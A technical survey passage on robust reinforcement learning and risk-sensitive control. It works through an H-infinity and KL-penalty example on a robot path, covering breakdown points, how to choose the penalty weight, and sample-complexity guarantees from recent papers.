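The other route, H-infinity control, makes no assumption about the distribution of the disturbance. It looks for a controller that keeps the total squared error below $\kappa^2$ times the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance is. ($\kappa$ is usually written $\gamma$, which here is the discount factor.) This requirement leads to a game in which the adversary is penalized $\kappa^2w^2$ for a push of $w$, and Başar and Bernhard's textbook develops the theory from that game. In the linear case, H-infinity control gives the same controller as the exponential cost when $\kappa^2=\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator*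 (2024) notes that H-infinity control considers the worst case, whereas the exponential cost assumes a probability model for the noise and a degree of risk aversion.

Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published as a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2005. They added $\kappa^2w^2$ to the reward and trained a "disturber" alongside the policy. Later work replaced their small function approximators with deep networks.

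### One state and one correction

Suppose the robot walks along a path, and $x$ is its sideways distance from the middle. At each step it makes a correction $u$ and a gust $w$ moves it:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim N(0,1)\ \text{under the nominal dynamics}.$$

The cost per step is $x^2+u^2$, with no discounting. The adversary sees the correction and then chooses the mean $m$ of the gust. The robot minimizes a cost, so the signs are the reverse of those used for rewards, and the adversary maximizes the cost minus its penalty.

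Try a cost-to-go of the form $Px^2$ plus a constant. The Bellman equation, without the constants, is

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_m\Big\{x^2+u^2+P(x+u+m)^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}m^2\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative in $m$ to zero gives the adversary's best push,

$$m=\frac{2P}{\lambda-2P}\,(x+u),$$

which is a maximum only if $\lambda>2P$. Putting it back turns the last two terms into $\tilde P(x+u)^2$, with $\tilde P=\lambda P/(\lambda-2P)$. The robot therefore plans as if being off the path in the next step were more expensive than it is. Its best correction is $u=-Kx$ with $K=\tilde P/(1+\tilde P)$, and the minimum is $(1+K)x^2$. This gives the modified Riccati equation:

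$$P=1+\frac{\tilde P}{1+\tilde P},\qquad \tilde P=\frac{\lambda P}{\lambda-2P}.$$

Lecture slides from a control course, Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, derive the matrix version from the exponential cost. In the one-dimensional case, substituting $P=1+K$ simplifies it to

$$K^2+K=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-2}.$$

With no adversary, the right side is 1 and $K$ is 0.618. As $\lambda$ falls, $K$ rises, so the robot corrects a larger share of its deviation at once. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the 2 becomes $2\sigma^2$, which is how the noise level enters Jacobson's controller.

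Weights from other sources need converting before they can be compared with $\lambda$. QuantEcon's *Robustness* solves the same game with a penalty of $\theta w^2$, so with unit noise $\theta=\lambda/2$. It keeps the same matrix formula when it replaces $w^2$ with a KL divergence, and so seems to omit a factor of 2.

### What robustness costs and what it buys

Under the nominal dynamics the deviation follows $x_{t+1}=(1-K)x_t+w_t$. Its long-run variance is $1/(K(2-K))$, so the average cost per step is

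$$\frac{1+K^2}{K(2-K)}.$$

A constant push of size $f$ that is missing from the simulator shifts the average deviation to $f/K$ and adds $f^2(1+1/K^2)$ to the cost. The table also includes a different kind of error, where the true dynamics multiply the deviation by 1.3 at every step before the correction and the gust are added.

| $\lambda$ | $K$ | Nominal average cost | Average cost, constant push of 1 | Average cost, deviation multiplied by 1.3 |
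|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 0.618 | 1.618 | 5.24 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 4.88 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 4.41 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 1.806 | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| toward 4 | toward 1 | toward 2 | toward 4 | toward 2.20 |

The first bit of robustness barely raises the nominal cost. At $\lambda=20$ the nominal cost rises by 0.4 percent and the cost under the push falls by 7 percent. At $\lambda=8$ the rise is 3.4 percent and the fall is 16 percent. Lowering $\lambda$ from 5 to 4 adds more to the nominal cost (0.19) than it saves under the push (0.08). The nominal cost rises so little at first because the ordinary policy minimizes it. A small change in $K$ therefore has only a second-order effect on the nominal cost, but it lowers the cost under the push in proportion to the change. The same is true for weak enough adversaries in any smooth problem whose ordinary policy is a true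 optimum.

Too strong an adversary can hurt even when the model is wrong. In the last column, the policy for $\lambda=5$ beats the limiting policy. Against a constant push, the policy for $\lambda=8$ beats the ordinary one only if the push exceeds about 0.25 standard deviations of the noise. This threshold rises to 0.37 for $\lambda=5$ and 0.49 in the limit.

A larger example from the Stanford slides shows the same pattern. It is a chain of state variables in which only the last state and the corrections are costly. Risk aversion here corresponds to $1/\lambda$. At a risk aversion of 1.25, the mean cost was 4.5 percent higher than the ordinary controller's, and the standard deviation of the cost was 8.4 percent lower. At a risk aversion of 2, the mean was 20 percent higher, but the standard deviation was only 10 percent lower.

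All the policies in the table do badly against the constant push compared with a controller that estimates it. If the push were known, the robot could offset it with a constant correction of −1, at a cost of 2.62 per step. The penalized problem leaves out this option because the robot does not learn from the disturbances it meets.

### The breakdown point

As $\lambda$ falls to 4, $P$ rises to 2 and the condition $\lambda>2P$ fails. Below 4 the problem has no finite solution. At the limit $K=1$, so the robot cancels its whole deviation at every step and each deviation equals the last gust. A push of $m$ then adds $m^2$ for the deviation and another $m^2$ for the correction, while the adversary's penalty is $\lambda m^2/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 4, the added cost exceeds the penalty by $(2-\lambda/2)m^2$, which grows without bound as the push gets larger. No other policy gives a finite solution,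 because $K=1$ has the smallest worst-case ratio of cost to squared push.

Breakdown can occur even in a finite episode. At $\lambda=3$, the Riccati recursion, run backward from the last step, gives $P=1$ and then $P=1.75$. The second value violates the condition, so a three-step episode has an infinite penalized cost. At $\lambda=3.9$, the penalized cost first becomes infinite at five steps.

The exponential cost gives a second explanation. The probability of a gust of size $w$ shrinks like $e^{-w^2/2}$, while the exponential of its cost grows like $e^{Pw^2/\lambda}$. Once $2P\ge\lambda$, the exponential grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so the expectation is infinite for every policy. Whittle calls this neurotic breakdown. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* explain it as pessimism so strong that it overrides what the decision maker knows about the statistics. They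 add that problems with quadratic rewards have an optimistic counterpart, euphoria.

The threshold depends on how the robot can respond. If the adversary had to commit to its push before the robot chose its correction, the robot could react to the push, and some weights below 4 would have finite solutions. A robot that fixes all its corrections in advance needs a much larger weight. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the exact condition for such plans. Applying it to ten steps of the example gives a threshold of about $\lambda = 90$, because without feedback the effect of an early gust stays in the deviation for the rest of the episode. As with any fixed penalty weight, the scale of the costs also matters. If all costs were ten times larger, the threshold for the robot with feedback would be 40.

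For a policy with a fixed $K$ of at most 1, the adversary's best reply is infinite when $\lambda<2(1+1/K^2)$. This threshold is 7.24 for the ordinary policy and about 24 for a half-trained policy with $K=0.3$. A $\lambda$ of 8 would therefore limit the damage to the finished policy but let the adversary do unlimited damage early in training. This is one argument for starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it as training proceeds.

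Nonlinear problems can also break down. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) links the absence of breakdown in continuous time to a finite eigenvalue, which measures how fast the expected exponential cost grows.

Bounded rewards keep the penalized cost finite. If the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $C$, the adversary's penalty never exceeds $C$, so its divergence is at most $C/\lambda$ and the penalized cost is at most $C$. The quadratic cost has no such cap. A cap does not make a small $\lambda$ useful, because all policies can then have nearly equal penalized costs, as they can under a very large budget.

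### The full KL adversary also adds noise

The adversary so far could only move the mean of the gust. An adversary that can choose any distribution also raises the variance, as in the earlier narrow-path example. The noise stays normal with the same mean as before, but its variance is $\lambda/(\lambda-2P)$, which is 1.78 at $\lambda=8$, 4.06 at $\lambda=5$, and infinite at the breakdown.

The extra variance adds the same constant to the cost in every state, so it does not change $K$. In this model, a KL penalty and a penalty on force therefore lead to the same policy, although the policy's value differs between the two. That the policies are the same depends on the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost.

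When the adversary has a budget, the permitted disturbances matter a great deal. In *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the robot observes the state imperfectly and the noise has a separate KL budget at each step, and the best policy is still linear. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that under its conditions the worst noise has mean zero and an inflated covariance, so that adversary does not push. Its disturbances must satisfy an orthogonality condition, which for zero-mean noise means that they are uncorrelated, whereas the push in the example grows with the current deviation and so depends on past gusts. An adversary that only added noise would leave $K$ at 0.618 on the path, because the ordinary controller does not depend on the noise level when it can observe the state. Petersen's *Minimax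 LQG Control* covers noise with a relative-entropy limit, which is another name for a KL budget.

### Choosing the weight from detection errors

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ according to how easily data could distinguish the adversary's worst-case model from the nominal model. A statistician sees $N$ steps of data, generated by either model with equal prior odds, and picks the model with the higher likelihood. The detection error probability is the average of the probability of picking the worst-case model when the nominal one is true and the probability of the reverse error. If it is near 50 percent, the data cannot separate the models and the worst case remains plausible, whereas if it is near zero, the data would have ruled the worst case out. The designer lowers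 $\lambda$ until the error probability falls to a chosen floor, such as 10 or 20 percent.

For a constant push of $g$ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is normal with variance $Ng^2$ and mean $Ng^2/2$ in favor of the true model. The error probability is then

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{g\sqrt N}{2}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A push of half a standard deviation over 16 steps gives $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9 percent. The total divergence is $16\times0.125=2$ nats.

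For models without a formula like this one, Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound. With a constant push, the bound is $\tfrac12e^{-Ng^2/8}$, which is 30.3 percent in this example and so quite loose. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a simple way to compute exact values for a class of consumption models with independent Gaussian errors.

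On the path, the worst-case push is proportional to the deviation, at $0.19x$ for $\lambda=8$ and $0.35x$ for $\lambda=5$. If we treat the log-likelihood ratio as approximately normal, 16 steps of data leave an error of about 34 percent at $\lambda=8$ and 22 percent at $\lambda=5$. After 200 steps, these fall to about 8 percent and below 1 percent. A designer with 200 logged steps and a floor of 20 percent would pick a $\lambda$ of about 12, which makes $K$ about 0.70. Anderson and colleagues' example with a state-dependent push suggests the approximation is reasonable for small pushes. Over 200 quarters, a state-dependent push averaging near 0.10 had a simulated error of 23.1 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for a constant push of that size. The gap was wider at 0.20, where the state-dependent push had an error of 5.4 percent and the constant push 7.9 percent.

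Anderson and colleagues call their test too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, treats mistaking either one for the other as equally bad, and stops after a fixed amount of data. The penalty weight also has to be recalibrated for each environment. For example, in their model of asset prices, the same weight produced a worst case that was easier to detect when consumption growth was persistent.

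A more serious objection for a robot is that a record can only reveal errors that were present when engineers made it. Logging would reveal a heavier load within minutes, but not if someone attaches the load after training. Whether the data would expose an adversary also depends on which adversary the designer tests. At $\lambda=5$ the full KL adversary quadruples the noise variance, which adds about 0.83 nats per step, and 16 steps would almost certainly expose it. Anderson and colleagues avoid this change in variance by working in continuous time with Brownian noise, where the adversary can only shift the noise's mean.

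### Adapting the weight to a target, or sweeping over it

A designer can also fix the amount of divergence and let the algorithm find the penalty weight $\lambda$. For a linear problem, QuantEcon solves for the worst-case pushes at a given weight, then adjusts the weight until the pushes' discounted sum of squares meets a target. The corresponding rule during training is to raise $\lambda$ when the measured divergence is above the target and lower it when the divergence is below. On the path, the force adversary's long-run average divergence is 0.022 nats per step at $\lambda=8$ and 0.080 at $\lambda=5$.

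This makes the strength of the adversary independent of the units of the cost, but the designer must now justify the target, which is effectively a budget. The rule can also fail near the breakdown. As $\lambda$ approaches 4, the divergence on the path rises only to 0.167 nats per step, so with a target of 0.2 the rule would keep lowering $\lambda$ past 4. The budgeted problem has the solution $K=1$ for that target, but a rule based only on the divergence will not stop there. A lower limit on $\lambda$ would prevent this if the designer knew where the breakdown was.

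Some methods adapt the weight to a different target. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, penalize the force by $\eta^2w^2$. They raise $\eta$ when the penalized cost is positive and lower it when the cost is negative, to find the smallest $\eta$ that keeps the penalized cost at or below zero. When the path has no random noise and the robot starts in the middle, this $\eta$ corresponds to $\lambda=4$, the most cautious row of the table. This target therefore gives the strongest guarantee in the table but also the highest nominal cost.

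In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) study disturbed observations. Their weight multiplies a robustness term, so a larger weight means more caution. They report that designers usually choose the weight by a hyperparameter sweep and then keep it fixed. They instead set a minimum worst-case return and adjust the weight during training to meet it. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but a required return may be easier to discuss with a client than a number of nats.

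A sweep for a dynamics adversary trains one policy for each of several values of $\lambda$ and tests them all on dynamics held out from training. It needs no theory of the simulator's errors, and it measures what the designer cares about. But the result depends on the test set. On the path, the sweep selects the limit at $\lambda=4$ if the held-out push is 1, about 6.5 if the push is 0.5, and an infinite $\lambda$ if there is no push. Each value also needs its own training run. If the designer can already list plausible dynamics for the test, training directly on a random mix of them is an obvious alternative. The best score is biased upward, as in the optimizer's curse, so an unbiased estimate needs a third set of dynamics.

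All of these methods still require the designer's judgment. A sweep seems most defensible when the held-out dynamics come from measurements of real robots, while using a detection error seems most defensible when the only evidence is a log from the system.

### What a linear model cannot show about neural policies

In the linear example, the best policy is a straight line for every $\lambda$, and the penalty only changes its slope. With a neural policy, changing $\lambda$ can produce an entirely different behavior. For example, a walking robot might switch to a different gait at some value of $\lambda$, and its nominal performance could then jump instead of changing smoothly as it does in the table.

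The nominal cost in the table has to rise as $\lambda$ falls, because $K=0.618$ is exactly optimal without an adversary. Deep reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact optimum, so an adversary could improve even the nominal performance, for instance by making the policy train in states it would otherwise seldom visit. It could also make training unstable and raise the nominal cost far more than in the table. A neural adversary also has no formula for the best push, so it may miss the worst disturbance.

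Morimoto and Doya's experiments extend slightly beyond the linear case. On a pendulum linearized around its upright position, their learned value function and controllers came close to the solution of the Riccati equation, although learning started from a controller already designed to be stable. On the full nonlinear pendulum, both the robust and the ordinary policy learned to swing it up with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary policy needed fewer swings. With a mass of 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3, only the robust policy got the pendulum up. These results show the trade-off from the table in a system where no Riccati equation applies, but the comparison covers only one altered pendulum with two state variables. Their pendulum model also has no random noise, so its penalty on force is not a KL penalty.

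## Learning penalized values from data: guarantees and small simulations

The calculations so far used the exact nominal dynamics. A learner usually has only samples from them, such as logged transitions or simulator runs. Estimating an entropic risk value from samples is harder than estimating a mean, because the value depends most on bad outcomes, and samples may contain few of them.

### Samples make a risk look smaller

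The obvious estimate replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ sampled next states:

$$\hat\rho = -\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-V(s'_i)/\lambda}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased. But the function $-\ln$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate as a whole is too high on average. For large $n$ the excess is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{2n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{-V/\lambda})}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-V/\lambda}\big)^2}.$$

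With 20 draws from the ledge's gamble on 10 or 0, the estimate at $\lambda=5$ averages 7.70, and the true value is 7.53. At $\lambda=1$ it averages 3.24, and the true value is 2.30. Nearly all of the error at $\lambda=1$ comes from samples with no falls. Each draw has a 10 percent chance of a fall, so about 12 percent of 20-draw samples contain none, and the estimate from those samples is 10.

With only one draw, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate is $V(s')$ itself. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action after every transition. If it used this estimate, its long-run average would be the nominal mean, and the adversary would have no effect.

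Rare outcomes limit every estimator. Tilting multiplies a nominal probability by at most $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst values of the next state. For a gap of 10, this factor is about 7 at $\lambda=5$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda=1$. In the ledge example, the fall has a nominal probability of 0.1, which can grow only tenfold, but the factor for a rarer fall can get close to 22,000.

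Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the true chance of a fall is either zero or 1 in 22,000. The gamble is worth 10 in the first case and 9.31 in the second. A learner choosing between the gamble and a sure 9.65 cannot tell which is better until it has seen a fall, which takes 22,000 draws on average in the second case. In general, estimating the value to within about a third of $\lambda$ can take on the order of $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Coarser estimates need far fewer samples. A 1 in 148 chance of a fall halves the gamble's value, and a few hundred draws will usually include one.

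A KL budget is even more sensitive to rare falls. With a budget of 0.408 nats, a fall with a nominal chance of one in a trillion still lowers the gamble's value from 10 to 9.82. At $\lambda=1$, the same fall changes the penalized value by only about 0.00000002, because the penalty for making such a remote outcome much more likely would exceed the resulting drop in value. The budgeted adversary incurs no penalty within its budget, so it uses the whole budget to make the fall more likely.

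### Regress first, take the logarithm afterwards

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way around the one-draw problem in 2023, called robust fitted-Z iteration. It learns the exponentiated value instead of the value:

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big],\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\ln Z(s,a).$$

The method starts with $Z=1$ everywhere. At each iteration it computes a target for every logged transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$,

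$$y=\exp\Big(-\frac1\lambda\max_{a'}\big[r(s',a')-\gamma\lambda\ln Z_k(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

and then fits $Z_{k+1}(s,a)$ to these targets by least squares. A least-squares fit to noisy targets estimates their conditional mean, which is exactly the expectation in the definition of $Z$. One next state per record is therefore enough. The logarithm still introduces some bias, but it now acts on a fit that pools many records, so the bias shrinks as the dataset grows.

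If 10 of 100 logged crossings of the ledge end in falls, then at $\lambda=5$ the target is 1 for each fall and $e^{-2}=0.135$ for each success. The mean target over all 100 crossings is 0.222, and $-5\ln 0.222$ recovers the value of 7.53.

Tang and colleagues use the same order of operations in their linear setting, where each transition distribution is a mixture of $d$ shared factors. They regress the exponentiated values on the mixture weights, replace any coefficient below the smallest possible value with that value, and then take the logarithm. They also subtract a margin from each estimated value, using a larger margin where data are sparse. This margin guards against gaps in the dataset and is separate from the adversary, which represents changes in the dynamics.

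The trick depends on the closed form for the KL penalty. For a general f-divergence, the dual formula contains a number $\eta$ that the learner must also estimate for each state-action pair. The algorithm in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023) keeps a table of these estimates and improves them by stochastic gradient steps between value updates. It stores a few numbers per state-action pair, whereas a full model also needs a number for every possible next state.

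Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, fit a second function $g(s,a)$ for problems with too many states to list in a table. Each iteration first chooses $g$ to minimize the dual loss averaged over the dataset, then holds $g$ fixed while fitting the action values by regression. Their proof covers KL, chi-square, total variation and several other divergences. For KL they recommend Zhang and colleagues' method, which does not need $g$.

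### How much data the guarantees require

Every guarantee for a fixed dataset needs an assumption about coverage. Zhang and colleagues require a constant $C$ such that no policy reaches any state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the pair appears in the data, under any dynamics the adversary might plausibly choose. Suppose the robot starts at the fork and a careful operator took the ledge in only 1 percent of the logged steps. Because a policy could always take the ledge, $C$ must be at least 100. If the operator never took it, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

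Zhang and colleagues define plausible dynamics as those with a divergence of at most $1/\lambda$ nats. This bound looks too small, because the divergence of the adversary's best reply can exceed it when values range up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Panaganti and colleagues use $1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$, which is always enough.

Given coverage, the expected loss of the policy after $K$ iterations on $N$ transitions is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

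$$\frac{2\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2C\gamma\,\lambda e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(4\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln|\mathcal F|}{N}}+5\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{N}}+\epsilon_c\Big).$$

Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions, and $\epsilon_c$ measures how far the best candidate can be from the targets computed from another candidate. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=10$, $\ln|\mathcal F|=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and the best possible coverage, $C=1$, a loss below 1 on a scale of 10 requires about $2.7\times10^{10}$ transitions. With $\lambda=1$ instead, it requires about $1.8\times10^{16}$.

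The factor $\lambda e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$ is smallest at $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$, and Zhang and colleagues infer that $\lambda$ should be of this order. The factor's growth at large $\lambda$ is less credible than its growth at small $\lambda$. It is probably an artifact, because the problem approaches an ordinary one as $\lambda$ grows and so does not become ever harder to learn. The proof treats the targets as spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, although they all lie close to 1 when $\lambda$ is large.

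Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor at small $\lambda$ is necessary, but they point to a related lower bound by Fei and colleagues (2020) that suggests it is. The example with one fall in 22,000 also supports this, since it requires about $e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$ samples. The upper bound grows like the square of that number, so a better proof may be able to tighten it.

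Other divergences avoid the exponential. A chi-square adversary can multiply a nominal probability by at most $1+\Delta/(2\lambda)$, which is 6 for $\Delta=10$ and $\lambda=1$. A total-variation penalty only requires estimating the mean of a capped value, which is easy once the lowest value is known. Tang and colleagues' bounds for $H$-step episodes reflect this. The table gives their leading factors for $H=10$, omitting logarithmic terms and the factors for features and coverage.

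| $\lambda$ | Total variation: $16H^2$ | Chi-square: $8H^2(1+3H/4\lambda)$ | KL: $16H\lambda e^{H/\lambda}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 6,800 | 3,500,000 |

The loss is proportional to these factors and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of logged episodes, so if a factor is ten times larger, keeping the loss the same takes a hundred times as many episodes. A designer who wants a very cautious policy from limited data has a statistical reason to consider a divergence other than KL, although the same $\lambda$ does not make the three adversaries equally strong.

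For chi-square, more caution may even require less data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, the proven minimum number of simulator draws, for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, is of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,\lambda^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

when $\lambda$ is at most about $1-\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the values. This minimum shrinks as the adversary gets stronger. One possible reason is that a very strong adversary makes the value depend mostly on the worst reachable outcome, and a learner can identify that outcome without measuring its probability precisely. The paper's upper bound moves the other way and grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the true requirement for strong adversaries is still unknown.

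### What a budget adds to the learning problem

Under a KL budget, each state-action pair has its own matching penalty weight, and the learner does not know it in advance. No single exponentiated value function can then serve all pairs, and the learner has to estimate the weights as well. Zhang and colleagues compare their bound with one for robust fitted Q-iteration, a 2022 method for total-variation budgets. That method searches a second class of functions $\mathcal G$ for the dual variable, and the transitions it needs grow like

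$$\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)}{(\rho\varepsilon)^2(1-\gamma)^6},$$

where $\rho$ is the budget. Zhang and colleagues' method has no $\mathcal G$ but has an exponential factor, so neither bound is smaller in every case. The divergences differ as well, and most of the gap comes from that difference.

Panaganti and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because both the penalty and the budget use total variation. Their bound for the penalty has the same form as the 2022 bound for the budget, with $\lambda$ replacing $1/\rho$. So for total variation, the known guarantees do not show that the penalty needs less data than the budget.

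For KL, the penalty has an advantage over a budget, at least in the linear setting. Tang and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for KL budgets assume a positive lower limit on the matching weight under every dynamics the adversary may choose. This assumption is hard to check, and the limit is hard to find. In the example with a one-in-a-trillion fall, a budget of 0.408 nats has a matching weight of about 0.42, and the weight goes to zero as the fall gets rarer. The limit enters those bounds through an exponential, just as $\lambda$ does, so a tiny limit makes them useless. With a penalty, the designer picks $\lambda$ and so knows the exponential factor before collecting any data.

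Budgets also require more computation. In the linear setting, budget methods search for the best dual variable separately for each feature at every time step, often with a general-purpose routine such as Nelder–Mead. KL and total-variation penalties have closed forms that make these searches unnecessary.

### Learning from one trajectory or by interaction

Many of these results assume that the learner has a well-spread dataset or can ask a simulator for a next state from any state-action pair. A robot that learns as it moves sees one long trajectory instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* includes an algorithm for this case, which updates only the pair that the robot has just visited. The proof assumes that the trajectory forgets its starting point quickly and keeps returning to every pair. For chi-square and $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$, the error after $t$ steps is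 at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d_{\min}^3\,t^{1/3}},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time spent at the least visited pair. Halving that share multiplies the number of steps in the guarantee by $2^9=512$. The bound is probably loose, and the paper suggests that averaging the iterates could improve the exponent of $t$ to one half.

Panaganti and colleagues combine logged data with new simulator runs. In each round, their hybrid algorithm runs the current policy in the nominal environment, adds the new transitions to the old ones and refits the values from the last time step backward. Because these runs supply the remaining data, the logged data only have to cover what the best robust policy visits under the nominal dynamics. This is a much weaker condition than the one for $C$. The number of samples grows like $H^3(\lambda+H)^2/\varepsilon^2$.

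This guarantee holds only for total variation and needs two further assumptions. The average prediction errors must have a low-dimensional linear structure, and every time step must have a known failure state that gives no reward and cannot be escaped. Panaganti and colleagues say the same algorithm would work for a total-variation budget. For KL and other divergences, their analysis would either need samples from the adversary's dynamics or produce a bound that grows exponentially with the horizon.

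Learning only by interaction is hard because the adversary can make the robot visit states that it almost never sees in training. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor drifts toward one wall with probability 0.3 at each step, and ten drifts in a row take it through a door. Behind the door the robot may lose its reward of 10, or nothing may happen. A budget of 1.21 nats per step lets the adversary make every drift certain, so the corridor's robust value depends entirely on what is behind the door. In the nominal environment, the robot gets there about once in 170,000 episodes. If reaching the door takes twenty drifts, the robot gets there about once in 29 billion episodes.

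Without discounting, a KL penalty limits this mismatch. The adversary tilts whole trajectories by their total reward, so it can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is now the range of the total reward. At $\lambda=5$ and $\Delta=10$ this bound is 7.4, however long the corridor is, and going through the door stays unlikely enough for the robot to ignore. With a discount factor and the nested objective, the factors from successive steps no longer cancel, and some of the mismatch can build up again.

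*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures this mismatch by the ratio between how often the worst-case dynamics and the nominal dynamics lead to a state. It proves that learning can take exponentially many episodes if the ratio is unbounded. Its algorithm's regret, the total reward lost while learning, depends on this ratio and on the number of episodes in the same way as the paper's lower bounds. The analysis covers both the budgeted and the penalized problem, whereas the earlier papers on learning by interaction that Tang and colleagues list, all from 2024, cover only the budgeted one.

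### Small simulations

The experiments in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* test whether the algorithms find the right values. The environment is a chain of ten states with two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Each step earns a reward of 1 until the agent reaches the last state, where it earns nothing. One action advances with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. The experiments use seven penalty weights from 0.5 to 10 and run both learning algorithms with 100 random seeds.

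With a model estimated from 1,000 draws per pair, the error in the values grew with $\lambda$, in line with the lower bound. The model-free algorithm's final error was instead larger for small $\lambda$. The paper attributes this mainly to the gradient steps for $\eta$, whose errors grow like $1/\lambda$. Increasing the number of gradient steps per update from 10 to 100 reduced the error.

On a single trajectory of 4 million steps, with the last state now leading back to the start, learning went badly at $\lambda=0.5$ but converged for large weights. Learning worked best when the agent chose both actions about equally often. None of these runs included a budgeted method or tested a policy under changed dynamics, so they provide evidence about estimation but not robustness.

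Zhang and colleagues compared a penalty with a budget on a ring of 14 states. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and it lands one state to the left or right of its intended state with probability $\alpha$ each. The ring has low-, medium- and high-risk zones, and the high-risk zone contains a reward of 5. At $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=10$, the best policy stays at this reward. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 moves it to the medium-risk zone, and then raising $\alpha$ to 0.15 moves it to the low-risk zone. Policy gradient with exact gradients found the optimal policy in 67 to 234 steps in all seven settings they tried, although the number of steps required by its convergence theorem is typically astronomically large.

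They then computed each policy's worst return under different KL budgets. The penalized policies beat the risk-neutral policy when the test budget was large. They were generally about as robust as a baseline policy optimized for a KL budget, and in one setting they were more robust once the test budget was well above 0.3 nats, which was larger than the baseline's training budget. Policies trained with a smaller $\lambda$ tended to do worse under small test budgets and better under large ones.

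This is direct evidence that a policy trained with a penalty can match one trained with a budget on the budget's own measure. The penalized policy could only do better on some other measure, because a policy optimized exactly for one budget is by definition the best at that budget. Both methods knew the dynamics exactly, so the comparison tests only planning and leaves open which method learns better from data.

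Zhang and colleagues tested fitted-Z iteration on a similar ring of 100 states, using a small neural network for $Z$. The learned policy was close to optimal and more robust than the risk-neutral policy, and the gap in robustness grew as $\lambda$ fell. They did not test a budgeted method. A typical run took about 5 hours on a modern GPU, whereas ordinary dynamic programming solves the same problem almost instantly when the dynamics are known.

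Training also became unstable at small $\lambda$ and needed careful tuning of the learning rate and batch size. The scale of $Z$ probably explains part of this. For a next state with value 10, $Z$ is 0.135 at $\lambda=5$, and an error of 0.001 in $Z$ shifts the value by 0.04. At $\lambda=1$, $Z$ is 0.000045, and the same error lowers the value from 10 to 6.9. A least-squares fit gives both errors the same small penalty.

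Tang and colleagues compared the penalized and budgeted approaches with policies learned from data. They used a simulated linear MDP and the problem of when to exercise an American put option, which is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a deadline. With suitably chosen penalty weights, their penalized method learned policies equivalent to those of the budgeted methods. It needed much less computation than the budgeted methods and about as much as methods for ordinary linear MDPs. In practice, a designer may not have a budgeted solution to guide the choice of weights, but the savings in computation do not depend on that choice.

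### What the guarantees leave open for deep networks

All the proofs with function approximation assume that the learner finds the best function in its class at every iteration. Gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee this, and the version of fitted-Z iteration that Zhang and colleagues ran takes only a limited number of gradient steps. Their method also maximizes over all actions to compute each target. They therefore consider it better suited to small action sets and leave continuous actions, such as motor torques, to future work.

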